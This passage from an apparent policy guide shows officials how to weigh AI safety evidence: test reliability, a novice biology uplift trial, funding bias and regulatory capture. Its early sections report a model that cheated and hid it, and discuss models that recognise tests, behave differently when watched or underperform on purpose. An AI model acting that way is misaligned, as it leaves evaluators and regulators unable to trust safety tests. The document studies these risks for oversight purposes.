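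METR found some reassurance in how openly the model misbehaved. OpenAI had detected and reported incidents of cheating and concealment, which suggested that the company would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR added that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying because it might have learned to hide them, so a clean record would be weak evidence of safety. The grounds for reassurance have looked weaker since the Hugging Face break-in came to light in July.

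### Models that recognise a test

Developers' own safety tests are often the only ones available when a model comes out. But a company chooses which tests to run and which results to publish, and a test may not measure what its name suggests. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, cite a review which found that many harmlessness benchmarks mostly reflected a model's general ability. A developer could therefore report a better safety score simply because its new model was more capable overall.

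A newer problem is that models can often tell when someone is testing them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish records of tests from records of real use. For a random pair with one record of each kind, the models rated the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors.

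This measured what models can do when asked. The evidence is less consistent on whether they think about testing unprompted and act on it. *SayDo* (2026) examined language models that control simulated robots. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous runs in which its written reasoning showed suspicion of a test, compared with 39% of the other runs. Suspicion may not have caused that difference, since an obvious hazard could make a model both more suspicious and more careful. *SayDo* found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes, and describes a run in which a model reasoned that refusing to pour a substance might be the "correct" behaviour in a simulated test, then poured it anyway.

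Experiments on the inner workings of models give stronger evidence that recognising a test can affect behaviour. Li and colleagues cite several in which researchers strengthened or suppressed the internal signals linked to test awareness, and the models' safety-related behaviour changed. A model may behave well because it treats the situation as monitored, or badly because it treats it as a simulation without consequences. It may also deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous skills.

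A regulator can ask the developer how often the model mentioned being tested and whether it behaved differently in those runs. A low count offers little reassurance, because a model may notice a test without mentioning it. The regulator should also ask what the developer means by awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that benchmark-based safety claims can mislead unless they specify which form of awareness they measure.

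### A trial with novices

A benchmark can't show how much a model helps the person using it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial to measure this in a working laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

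The main measure was whether people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Only nine people finished, so the estimate is very imprecise despite the size of the trial, and it would be wrong to report it as proof that AI doesn't help. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the success rate without AI is 6.6%, that interval covers rates with AI from 1.6% to 17%. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few completions would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

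Some other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference slightly too small to pass the usual statistical test. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. An analysis that pooled all the tasks put the benefit at about 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. But Hong and colleagues devised that analysis after the trial, when they knew that few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered in advance.

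The trial is evidence that mid-2025 models did not give novices a large boost at these tasks, and a boost of more than about 2.6 times is unlikely. It does not rule out a smaller one, and it provides little information about late-2026 models or skilled users. The researchers warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. The trial was easier than reality in one respect, because participants did not have to obtain materials or equip a laboratory.

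The same project also tested forecasts. Before the results were known, biology experts and superforecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would succeed. The second figure was about five times too high, an error too large to blame on chance. One error doesn't discredit forecasting, and officials will still need forecasts where nobody can run a trial. But they should label forecasts as predictions, and revise or replace them when someone measures the actual outcome.

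### Incidents, reported and unreported

Real incidents aren't artificial the way tests are, and a single well-documented case can prove that a kind of failure is possible. They are much less useful for estimating how often it happens, because that requires knowing how many times people used the system without trouble and how many failures nobody reported. Companies have little reason to disclose the details unless a law requires it. In early 2023, users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problems but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on what had caused them, so other developers could not learn from the case.

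A clean record can also be less informative than it looks. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times without disaster before it exploded in 1986, and that this helped persuade engineers to disregard safety warnings. Nine successes are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a chance of disaster as high as 28% per flight. Millions of uneventful conversations with a chatbot are much stronger evidence, but mainly about similar conversations. They provide little evidence about what the same model would do as an agent with access to a company's computers.

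### Preprints

Much of the research in this field reaches officials as preprints, papers that their authors post online before other scientists have reviewed them. Peer review can take six months to two years, by which time the models under study may be obsolete. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on AI that people and organisations sent to US federal agencies. Preprints made up 41.9% of the citations to research. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 43.5% later appeared in a peer-reviewed publication, and some of the rest were too recent to have done so.

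Tran and colleagues compare their figure of 41.9% with a finding by Suh and Byrne that citation of preprints in "AI policy documents" rose from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024. *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (Suh, Bang and Han, 2025), an earlier paper on the trend that its authors have since withdrawn and replaced, counted academic publications about AI and policy that cited at least one preprint. Unless the newer study changed the method, the rise describes what scholars cite, not how much governments rely on unreviewed work. The share of papers that cite any preprint is also a different quantity from the share of citations that go to preprints, so the similarity between the two figures may be a coincidence.

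Unreviewed work has already misled public bodies. In November 2024, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted a paper on AI's effects on scientific discovery and product innovation. The European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service referred to it, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*. In May 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had investigated the paper, had no confidence in the truth of the research, and wanted the paper withdrawn.

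Invented references are a more routine problem. One study found nearly 150,000 of them in papers posted on four preprint servers in 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'*. An adviser can at least check that the key references exist.

However, a department that refused to read preprints would do worse. It would miss the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which came out as a preprint and is better evidence than most reviewed papers on the subject. It makes more sense to ask whether the researchers registered their plan in advance, whether outsiders can see the data, and whether another team has replicated the result.

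### How far to move after a warning or a pass

Once an official has a rough idea of how reliable a test is, Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that its result should make. The official needs a starting probability and two error rates: how often the test catches a dangerous model, and how often it wrongly flags a safe one. All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 5% of new models are dangerous in some defined way, and that a test catches 80% of those but also flags 10% of safe models. The probability that a flagged model is dangerous is then:

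(0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.04 ÷ 0.135 ≈ 30%

It may be easier to imagine 1,000 models, of which 50 are dangerous and 950 are safe.

| Result | Dangerous models with this result | Safe models with this result | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One warning | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Warnings from two independent tests | 32 | 9.5 | 77% |
| One warning, then a fresh report on the same data | 40 | 95 | 30% |
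| A pass | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |
| A pass, if dangerous models often recognise the test | 35 | 855 | 3.9% |

A warning makes a model six times as likely to be dangerous, yet about 70% of the flagged models are safe. That might justify a second test but not a ban. If a second, independent test also gives a warning, the probability that the model is dangerous rises to about 77%. Two tests are independent if they don't tend to make the same mistakes about the same models. Three newspaper articles and a think-tank report about one experiment count as one piece of evidence. Results from two laboratories that use the same questions are only partly independent, since a bad question will mislead them both.

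The last row assumes that dangerous models recognise the test and behave well, so the test catches only 30% of them. A pass then lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 5% to 3.9%, which is too small a change to be worth much attention. A warning from the same test would still raise it from 5% to about 14%.

People who start with different estimates of the danger will still disagree after seeing the same result. In this example, a sceptic who starts at 1% should move to about 7% after one warning, and a worried colleague who starts at 20% should move to about 67%. The warning multiplies the odds of danger by eight in both cases. An adviser can report that multiplier separately from the starting probability, so that ministers can see which part comes from the test.

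The same arithmetic applies to the laboratory trial. The chance of a non-significant result was about 64% if AI doubled the odds of success, and at least 95% if AI had no effect. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely should therefore lower the chance of a doubling only from 50% to about 40% after learning the result. The detailed figures justify a somewhat larger drop, because slightly fewer people succeeded with AI than without it.

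The method's weak point is that nobody knows the error rates of most AI safety tests. To estimate how often a test would miss a dangerous model, testers can plant a known fault in a model and count how often the test finds it, though a planted fault may be easier to detect than a natural one. To estimate how often the test raises false alarms, they can run it on older models with a long safe record. If a developer can't supply either figure, an official can repeat the calculation with a pessimistic guess and see whether the decision changes.

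## Checking who paid for the research

Developers usually hold the information that an official needs to judge a safety test, and they profit if the result is favourable. Medical researchers have studied this kind of arrangement and found that sponsored research favours the sponsor more often than independent research does, a pattern they call the funding effect. Companies also influence policy through lobbying and campaign donations, but their influence on research is easier to miss, because a sponsored study looks much like any other.

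### How money shapes results without fraud

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company can shape the evidence even when every researcher involved acts honestly. This can start with the choice of research question. Coca-Cola has funded extensive research on the link between obesity and a sedentary lifestyle. The link may well be real, but studying it draws attention away from sugar. Research on why people share false headlines can similarly draw attention away from the design of social media platforms.

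A developer that wants a low figure for marginal risk can also compare its new model with existing AI models instead of a search engine, without breaking any rule.

Researchers must then choose a measure and decide what counts as a finding. They usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Meta used a looser threshold of 10% in published research on its platform's benefits for well-being. In studies of the 2020 US election, Meta and its academic partners applied a correction for testing many outcomes at once, which makes significance harder to reach. One of these studies estimated that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. After the correction, the significance figure for this effect was 7.6%, so the researchers did not count it as significant, although it would have passed the 10% threshold Meta had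 used for benefits. Such corrections are good practice, but a company that applies stricter standards to harms than to benefits will make its product look better than it is.

Companies also control researchers' access to data. Academics in Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Meta, waited almost two years for their data. They had produced several papers before anyone discovered that the data left out nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that the omission was deliberate. AI developers have similar control over what outsiders can study.

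Selective publication can distort the evidence even if every study is sound. Suppose a product causes harm, and a good study has a 60% chance of detecting it. The company that makes it runs ten studies, six of which detect the harm, and publishes only the four that don't. Independent researchers run five, three of which detect it, and publish them all. A reviewer will find nine published studies, only three of which report harm, although nine of all fifteen studies detected it.

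A sponsor can also influence research without telling anyone what to find, by funding scientists whose honest views already suit it. In heart medicine, drug companies funded scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective. The funding made many of those scientists prominent, and their methods gained more influence over the field as a result.

The last opportunity comes when researchers write their conclusions. The laboratory trial with novices described earlier could honestly carry the headline "no significant benefit from AI" or "AI may give a modest benefit". Readers who see only the headline will get a different impression of the same data depending on which one is used.

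### What medicine has measured

The best measurements come from research on drugs and medical devices, where most trial reports declare their funding and are similar enough to compare. The leading review, Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), combined 75 papers that each compared sponsored studies with others. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

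The main results are risk ratios. A ratio of 1.27 means that favourable results were 1.27 times as common in sponsored studies. If 60 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 76 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on efficacy | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 | Moderate |
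| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 | Very low |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 | Low |

The conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed with their own results less often (risk ratio 0.83, from six papers), which suggests that some of the bias enters when researchers write up their findings. Checking the methods would not have exposed the problem, because sponsored studies were no worse at randomising participants or keeping track of them, and were better at blinding (hiding which treatment each participant received). Cochrane concluded that there is an industry bias that the standard checks cannot explain.

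Part of the difference could reflect better products, because nobody assigned sponsors to studies at random and companies may prefer to pay for trials of products they already have good reason to think will work. The reviewers could not combine the sizes of the treatment effects, so the ratios show how often results favoured the sponsor but not how much the studies exaggerated the benefits. The figures on harms are too imprecise to show a difference, which limits their use for safety research. The search for papers ended in 2015.

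Later work also links industry funding to favourable results. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials that industry alone had paid for (92%), compared with 85 of 106 trials with mixed funding (80%). In surgery, the evidence is mixed. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 studies, of which five found an association and six did not. An official should therefore treat the funding effect as common but varying in size between fields, and should not apply the figure of 1.27 to AI.

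### How tobacco companies paid for doubt

The tendency in the medical figures can arise without a plan, but tobacco companies had one. In 1954 the heads of the largest US firms set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee with John Hill, who ran a public relations company. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill persuaded them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it. The historian Allan Brandt argues in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* (2012) that the campaign worked by creating a scientific controversy and depended on giving academics financial ties to the industry.

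Lawsuits later forced the companies to release millions of internal documents. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* uses them to show how the companies responded to evidence that smoke harms non-smokers. A 1978 report for their trade association recommended developing and publicising medical evidence that passive smoking was harmless. Notes from a 1988 industry meeting in London record a proposal to set up teams of scientists in key countries "to keep the controversy alive". Lawyers chose many of the industry's research projects, including work on genetic causes of lung disease and on the effects of stress and low-protein diets. Some of these were reasonable scientific subjects, but they shifted attention away from tobacco. In a 1986 memo, a company lawyer advised an affiliated firm to stop producing information abroad that could help plaintiffs.

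A 1998 legal settlement dissolved the Tobacco Industry Research Committee's successor and two other industry bodies. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* reports that a 2006 court ruling banned US tobacco companies from recreating them.

Critics of AI companies often cite this history, which shows that an industry can behave this way but doesn't establish that AI companies have. Bero points out that most industries have never had to open their files, so outsiders can't tell whether they behave in the same way. The incentives also differ. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, notes that some leading figures in AI publicly emphasise the dangers of what their companies build. A cynic might reply that these warnings make regulators more dependent on the companies. A developer can gain both from research that plays down present harms and from research that makes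 its future models sound formidable, so an official has to ask in each case which result would have helped the sponsor.

### Who pays for AI research

Early studies of AI counted ties between academics and companies. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) examined faculty at a few prestigious universities. Hiscott reports that 88% of those in AI and 97% of those in AI ethics had at some point worked for large technology companies or received money from them. This measure is very broad, since it includes jobs that ended long ago. Birhane and colleagues (2022) read 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019 to see which values they expressed. They found far more discussion of performance than of users' rights or ethical principles, and only 2% of the papers mentioned any potential for harm. The field has changed a great deal since the period these studies cover.

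In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) checked about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences for acknowledgements of company funding. The share with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These figures are minimums because they miss funding that authors did not acknowledge. The sample also leaves out NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Of the company-funded papers, 12% were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with public or non-profit funding and 2% of those with none.

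*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five leading companies with six American universities. It found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025, of which 383, about a third, came from the companies. Including more universities would lower that fraction, so it isn't industry's share of the whole field. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for this work than any of the six universities.

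The companies concentrated on testing models and on alignment (training models to behave as intended). Most research on bias came from the universities. Strauss and colleagues conclude that the companies severely neglect risks that appear once a product is in use, but their counts support a more mixed conclusion. The table shows the counts per 1,000 papers on generative AI because the universities published more than twice as many in total.

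| Subject | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Medical settings | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 8 | 16 |
| Influence on behaviour, such as persuasion and addiction | 4 | 4 |

The companies published relatively little on medicine and misinformation, but about twice as much as the universities on accuracy, which their customers care about. Both groups published almost nothing on persuasion or addiction. The counts are rough because they come from keywords in titles and abstracts, and many of the papers are not about safety. Still, they suggest that a government relying on company research would learn more about faulty answers than about misinformation.

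Researchers have studied undisclosed ties more closely in social media research, which involves some of the same companies. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in leading journals. It found that 49% had an author with a recent tie to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft that the journals' rules would require disclosing, but only 20% disclosed a tie anywhere in the text. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie. Company ties were common in research on people who share misinformation and rare in research on how platforms work. This fits the worry that money steers attention towards users, though the study can't show that money caused the pattern. The study also counts co-writing a paper with a company employee as a tie, so the 49% figure doesn't mean that half the papers are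 biased.

### Foundations and other non-profit funders

Charitable foundations also pay for research on AI risk, and an official should ask them the same questions. A foundation that exists to prevent an AI catastrophe has no product to protect, and it usually can't control access to the models. But it chooses which questions to fund, and it may prefer researchers who already share its concerns. A group that depends on its grants may hesitate to publish a finding that the danger is small. If one foundation pays for a survey, a forecasting project and a testing laboratory, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had separate funders.

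Bero expects public health groups, like companies, to select and interpret evidence to support the position they already hold, although companies usually have more money to spend on doing so. The American Cancer Society supported Bero's own work on tobacco. A sceptical reader may see that as a reason to check the work, and can do so because the tobacco documents are public.

Strauss and colleagues received funding from the Sloan, Omidyar and Patrick J. McGovern foundations for their study, which came from the AI Disclosures Project and recommends that companies disclose more. They named their funders and published their counts, so readers can see that the companies did relatively well on accuracy. They attribute the companies' priorities partly to commercial incentives and partly to a philosophy centred on existential risk, which they say also spread to university centres. Counting papers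 cannot separate those two causes. Gnewuch and Ruas do not isolate the role of foundations either, because they combine non-profit and government funding, which together supported 51% of the papers from 2018 to 2022.

Communities can have preferences too. Some participants interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) doubted that company research was neutral, while another thought people in AI safety were probably prejudiced against traditional academic work.

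### The disclosure dispute

In 2024, seventeen researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which argued that governments should demand strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that commit them heavily. Casper and colleagues found that five of the authors had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not list. One was Meta's vice president of AI research. The others had co-founded companies, including World Labs, Databricks and Together AI, that future AI rules might affect. In October 2024 the article gained a note saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note did not name the authors or companies.

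A successor article appeared in *Science* in July 2025 with a somewhat different group of 20 authors. Its acknowledgements listed company roles for eight of them, including three of the five whose ties Casper and colleagues had identified.

The criticism of the 2024 article was fair. A legislator reading it would have seen a list of university scientists, with no way to know that some had a financial interest in the outcome. The same information matters when governments choose members for official panels, including the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. But the missing disclosures do not show that the argument is wrong, or even that the money influenced it. Twelve authors with no such tie on the critics' list also signed the article. The 2025 version also recommended that governments make major AI companies disclose more about their safety practices, which is hard to explain as a favour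 to the companies.

A source with a conflict of interest can still be right. The US Environmental Protection Agency revised its 1992 assessment of second-hand smoke partly because some of the tobacco industry's criticisms were valid. Officials should check a claim more carefully when its author has a conflict of interest, but they have to check the claim itself. A conflict matters most when readers can't do this. Anyone can evaluate an argument about how much evidence a law should require, but when a company reports that its model passed a private test, readers have little to go on except their trust in the company.

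### If only the companies have the models

Some people object that independent research on frontier models is unrealistic. Companies have the models, the records of how people use them and many of the best researchers. A government that avoided working with these companies would get weaker evidence and might write rules that don't work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who strongly criticize industry influence, accept part of this objection and do not want a complete barrier between companies and universities.

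The US National Cancer Institute once reasoned the same way. According to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, it invited tobacco companies to help plan research on a less hazardous cigarette because they knew the product better and would have to make any safer version. Both reasons were sensible, but the arrangement let the companies help choose the research as well as explain the product.

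A government can use a developer's knowledge without letting the developer control the research. The developer can supply the model, explain how it works and point out mistakes in a draft. Outside researchers should choose the questions, keep the raw results and decide what to publish. The developer can ask them to remove trade secrets or dangerous details, but should not be able to block an unwelcome conclusion. In the studies of the 2020 election, by contrast, Meta had to approve every experimental design, and the independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". Researchers don't need a developer's permission to study models that anyone can download, but the most capable models are usually not among them.

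### A check for officials

The questions suggested earlier for preprints, about registration, data and replication, also apply to sponsored studies, in a stricter form. With two more about the sponsor, they make a list of five:

1. **Disclosure:** who paid for the study, employed its authors or supplied the model and data, and which result would have helped them?
2. **Pre-registration:** did the researchers publish their question, measures and planned analysis before anyone involved had seen the data?
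3. **Data access:** can outsiders examine the raw results, including those from tests that the researchers abandoned?
4. **Independent replication:** has a team with different funding reached the same result with a design of its own?
5. **Discounting:** how likely would this sponsor have been to publish the same result if the claim were false?

A department shouldn't rely on a disclosure statement that lists no conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared journal editors' CVs with public records in a 2026 study and found that the records showed only 14% of the years in which the editors had company funding. The department should therefore ask authors directly about past jobs, shares, consulting and special access to data, as well as grants.

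Pre-registration can fail as well, because a company that already holds the data can look at it before registering a plan. The 2020 election studies were pre-registered, but Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study period and did not disclose them when the research came out. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters to a factory only while someone measures its pollution. Strictly requiring pre-registration can also penalise independent researchers, who often have to reanalyse existing data.

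The most extreme way to discount sponsored research is to ignore it. *Tobacco in Australia*, a reference work, reports that the *BMJ*, *PLOS Medicine* and several other journals refuse research with tobacco funding. It also cites a review of tobacco papers in one toxicology journal, which found that 76% of the papers with industry authors reached self-serving conclusions and none reached an unfavourable one. Refusing all company research on AI would be a mistake, because much of it has no substitute and some goes against the company's own position. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, for example, led the company to withdraw a benchmark it had recommended.

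An official can calculate a partial discount with the same arithmetic as in the earlier example of warnings and passes. Suppose, using invented figures, that the official thinks a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. An independent laboratory would pass 80% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones. The developer chooses easier tests, so it would pass 90% of safe models and 50% of dangerous ones.

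| Published result | Probability of danger if the laboratory ran the test | Probability of danger if the developer ran the test |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 6% | 12% |
| Warning | 50% | 56% |

The developer's pass still lowers the estimate, but by much less than the laboratory's. Its warning raises the estimate slightly more than the laboratory's does, because a test that passes models so easily rarely gives a false alarm. If the developer would have found a way to publish a pass whatever the model was like, the estimate should stay at 20%. An official can choose realistic figures by checking how often the developer's earlier results held up when outsiders repeated the tests.

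## Checking who shapes the agenda: lobbying, public comments and regulatory capture

A company can influence policy without paying for any research. It can persuade officials to worry about one risk instead of another, offer them a draft bill, or help elect people who already agree with it. Campaigners for stricter rules do the same. Much of this influence is legitimate, but it can turn into regulatory capture, which people allege far more often than they prove.

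### What counts as capture

Harvard professors Daniel Carpenter and David Moss define regulatory capture as a process that consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself" (quoted in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, New Rambler Review). The same test can apply to any other interested party, such as a foundation or a profession.

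A rule doesn't meet this definition just because it pleases an industry. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) compares the usual evidence of capture to a murder case in which neighbours heard the victim arguing with his son a few days earlier. The argument gives the police a reason to investigate the son, but it isn't enough to convict him. One of the book's examples is an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would come to share the railroads' views. Scholars have often cited the letter as proof that the railroads captured the commission, but it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the outcome predicted.

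In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, a chapter of the same book, Carpenter lists reasons other than capture why a rule might match an industry's wishes. Officials may be representing people who have a fair claim to be heard, or they may have good reasons to treat some firms differently. Sometimes the public and the industry want the same thing. To prove capture, an accuser has to show that the industry wanted the change and acted to get it, that its action caused the change, and that the result harmed the public interest.

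Suppose a trade association asks an agency for 50 changes to a draft rule and gets 30 of them. Independent reviewers who don't know who made the requests would have accepted 27 of those 30 on their merits. Only the other three need another explanation, but one of them could matter more than all the rest if it exempts the largest companies.

The public interest is the hardest part to establish. In a ProMarket essay, Carpenter suggests using the purposes legislators wrote into statute, and asking whether an agency has departed from them under industry pressure. He also treats capture as a matter of degree, from a slight lean towards industry to policy that companies effectively write themselves. The statutory benchmark works less well for AI in the United States, because Congress has not yet agreed on a general law for frontier models. Experts don't agree on the aims either. *How Do AI Companies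 “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports 14 different goals for regulation, drawn from 17 interviews with AI policy experts. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven.

### How companies reach officials

Wei and colleagues held those interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with people in American government, universities and think tanks. They showed each expert a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy. The table gives the six that came up most often.

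| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | What the experts described |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and remedies officials consider | 15 | Warnings that rules would cost America a race with China, and voluntary company policies that become the template for law |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Influence through academia | 10 | Money and computing power for university laboratories |
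| Information management, or controlling what officials learn | 9 | Withholding details of models and training data while publicising favourable examples |
| Status | 7 | Officials who want to be close to a famous chief executive |
| Influence through the media | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |

These counts reflect what the experts considered important, not how much each channel changes policy. The researchers did not choose the experts at random, and they excluded anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Even so, most of the experts did not think industry had captured American AI policy. Their main fear was that capture would lead to weak rules or none.

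Agenda-setting can be hard to notice because it often looks like help. One former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they have more data than anyone else, and compared arguing with them to disputing the military's own statistics with the military. Officials usually can't get useful information from a company without also hearing points that serve its interests. The same staffer recalled a hearing at which experts from a cryptocurrency exchange gave a mixture of both.

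According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. In the same year, 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission were with industry. These figures measure access but don't show what the companies asked for. That matters because, according to press reports that Wei and colleagues cite, many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

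Birhane, Angius and colleagues take a broader view of the problem in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026). They defined 27 mechanisms that enable capture and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. One of the two most common categories was "elusion of law", which covers breaches and contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. Under Carpenter's definition, breaking a law counts as capture only if the company also persuades the authorities to tolerate it. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, so their count is not enough to justify their call to treat it as an emergency.

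### What public comments show

Before a US federal agency issues a rule, it generally has to publish a draft, invite written comments from anyone and consider them. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner warned that well-resourced groups could gain an advantage by submitting large amounts of technical material. She called this information capture, a term that now also covers influencing regulators through the complexity or selection of the information they receive.

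Tran and colleagues looked for signs of regulatory capture in AI policy. They gathered 13,698 comments from 40 dockets (public files for proposed rules and requests for information) at 10 agencies. They analysed 2,664 of these after removing duplicates, comments shorter than two pages and files without usable text. Individuals wrote at least 8,327 of the removed comments, so the results mostly describe organisations. The researchers then used a language model to extract citations. In a test sample, it found between 81% and 90% of the citations that human readers had marked.

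| Commenter | Sources cited, relative to a business comment of equal length | Share of cited research that was the commenter's own | Share of that own research that was in preprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 2.4 | 40.3% | 38.5% |
| Civil society organisation | 2.3 | 13.7% | 48.6% |
| Government body | 2.2 | 15.6% | 18.5% |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | 1.6% | 28.6% |
| Business | 1 | 15.6% | 64.1% |
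| Individual | 0.6 | Not given | Not given |

Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses relied mainly on websites, a category that ranges from news stories to technical reports on company blogs. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone are probably not a means of information capture, and note that companies that call for evidence-based policy cite comparatively little evidence themselves.

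The first point needs qualifying because it compares comments of equal length, whereas Wagner's concern was total volume, and businesses submitted more of the analysed comments (709) than any other group. Businesses may also leave the formal evidence to their trade associations, which cited legal sources more than three times as often as the businesses did. And we can't tell from citations what a company knows about its own models but has decided not to mention. In the interviews by Wei and colleagues, nine experts mentioned controlling the information officials receive, and only one mentioned flooding them with it. Missing information is probably a greater risk for AI regulators than too much information.

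The paper's figures show that universities cited their own research far more often than businesses did, in 40.3% of the research they cited compared with 15.6%, so its statement that businesses "most often refer to their own research" is misleading. The figures do support the narrower claim that businesses' self-cited research was more likely to be unreviewed. Only 38 commenters, including 13 civil society organisations and 10 businesses, accounted for 55% of all self-citation, which includes links to an organisation's own website. One of the paper's statistical models also lists 26 dockets instead of 40, which is another reason not to rely on the exact ratios.

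After allowing for comment length and differences between organisations, Tran and colleagues found no significant difference in how much each type of commenter relied on preprints. The heavy use of preprints in these comments, described earlier, is therefore not a sign of industry influence.

A citation to a comment in the final rule is also weak evidence of influence. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups, and Love argues that they did so to protect the rule in court. Other researchers, however, have found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Determining whether comments changed a particular rule requires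 comparing its drafts. Tran and colleagues could not do this for AI, because many of the dockets they studied have not led to regulation.

Political groups select evidence, as companies do. Furnas and colleagues, whose study Tran and colleagues also summarise, examined the research cited by congressional committees and think tanks aligned with the two main American parties. Only 5% of the cited papers were cited by both sides. A legislator who reads only reports from their own side could therefore see a lot of sound science and still miss most of the research the other side relies on. An adviser can reduce the problem by asking each side for the best study against its own position.

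### Whether influence changes which risks get priority

People who disagree about AI risk often accuse each other of distorting the agenda. Critics of the industry say that it plays down present harms. One AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues that attention to generated text and images lets developers disown the use of their models in policing, surveillance and war. The researcher added that companies treat demographic diversity in generated pictures as the main ethical test, although it covers very little of the harm. This is one person's informed view, and the counts of company research described earlier gave mixed support to the critics' claim, since companies published little on misinformation but a good deal on false answers. In the news articles that Birhane and colleagues examined, the most common arguments against regulation were that it stifles innovation, creates red tape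 or threatens the national interest. A company can use these arguments without denying that a harm exists, and they apply to future risks as much as to present ones.

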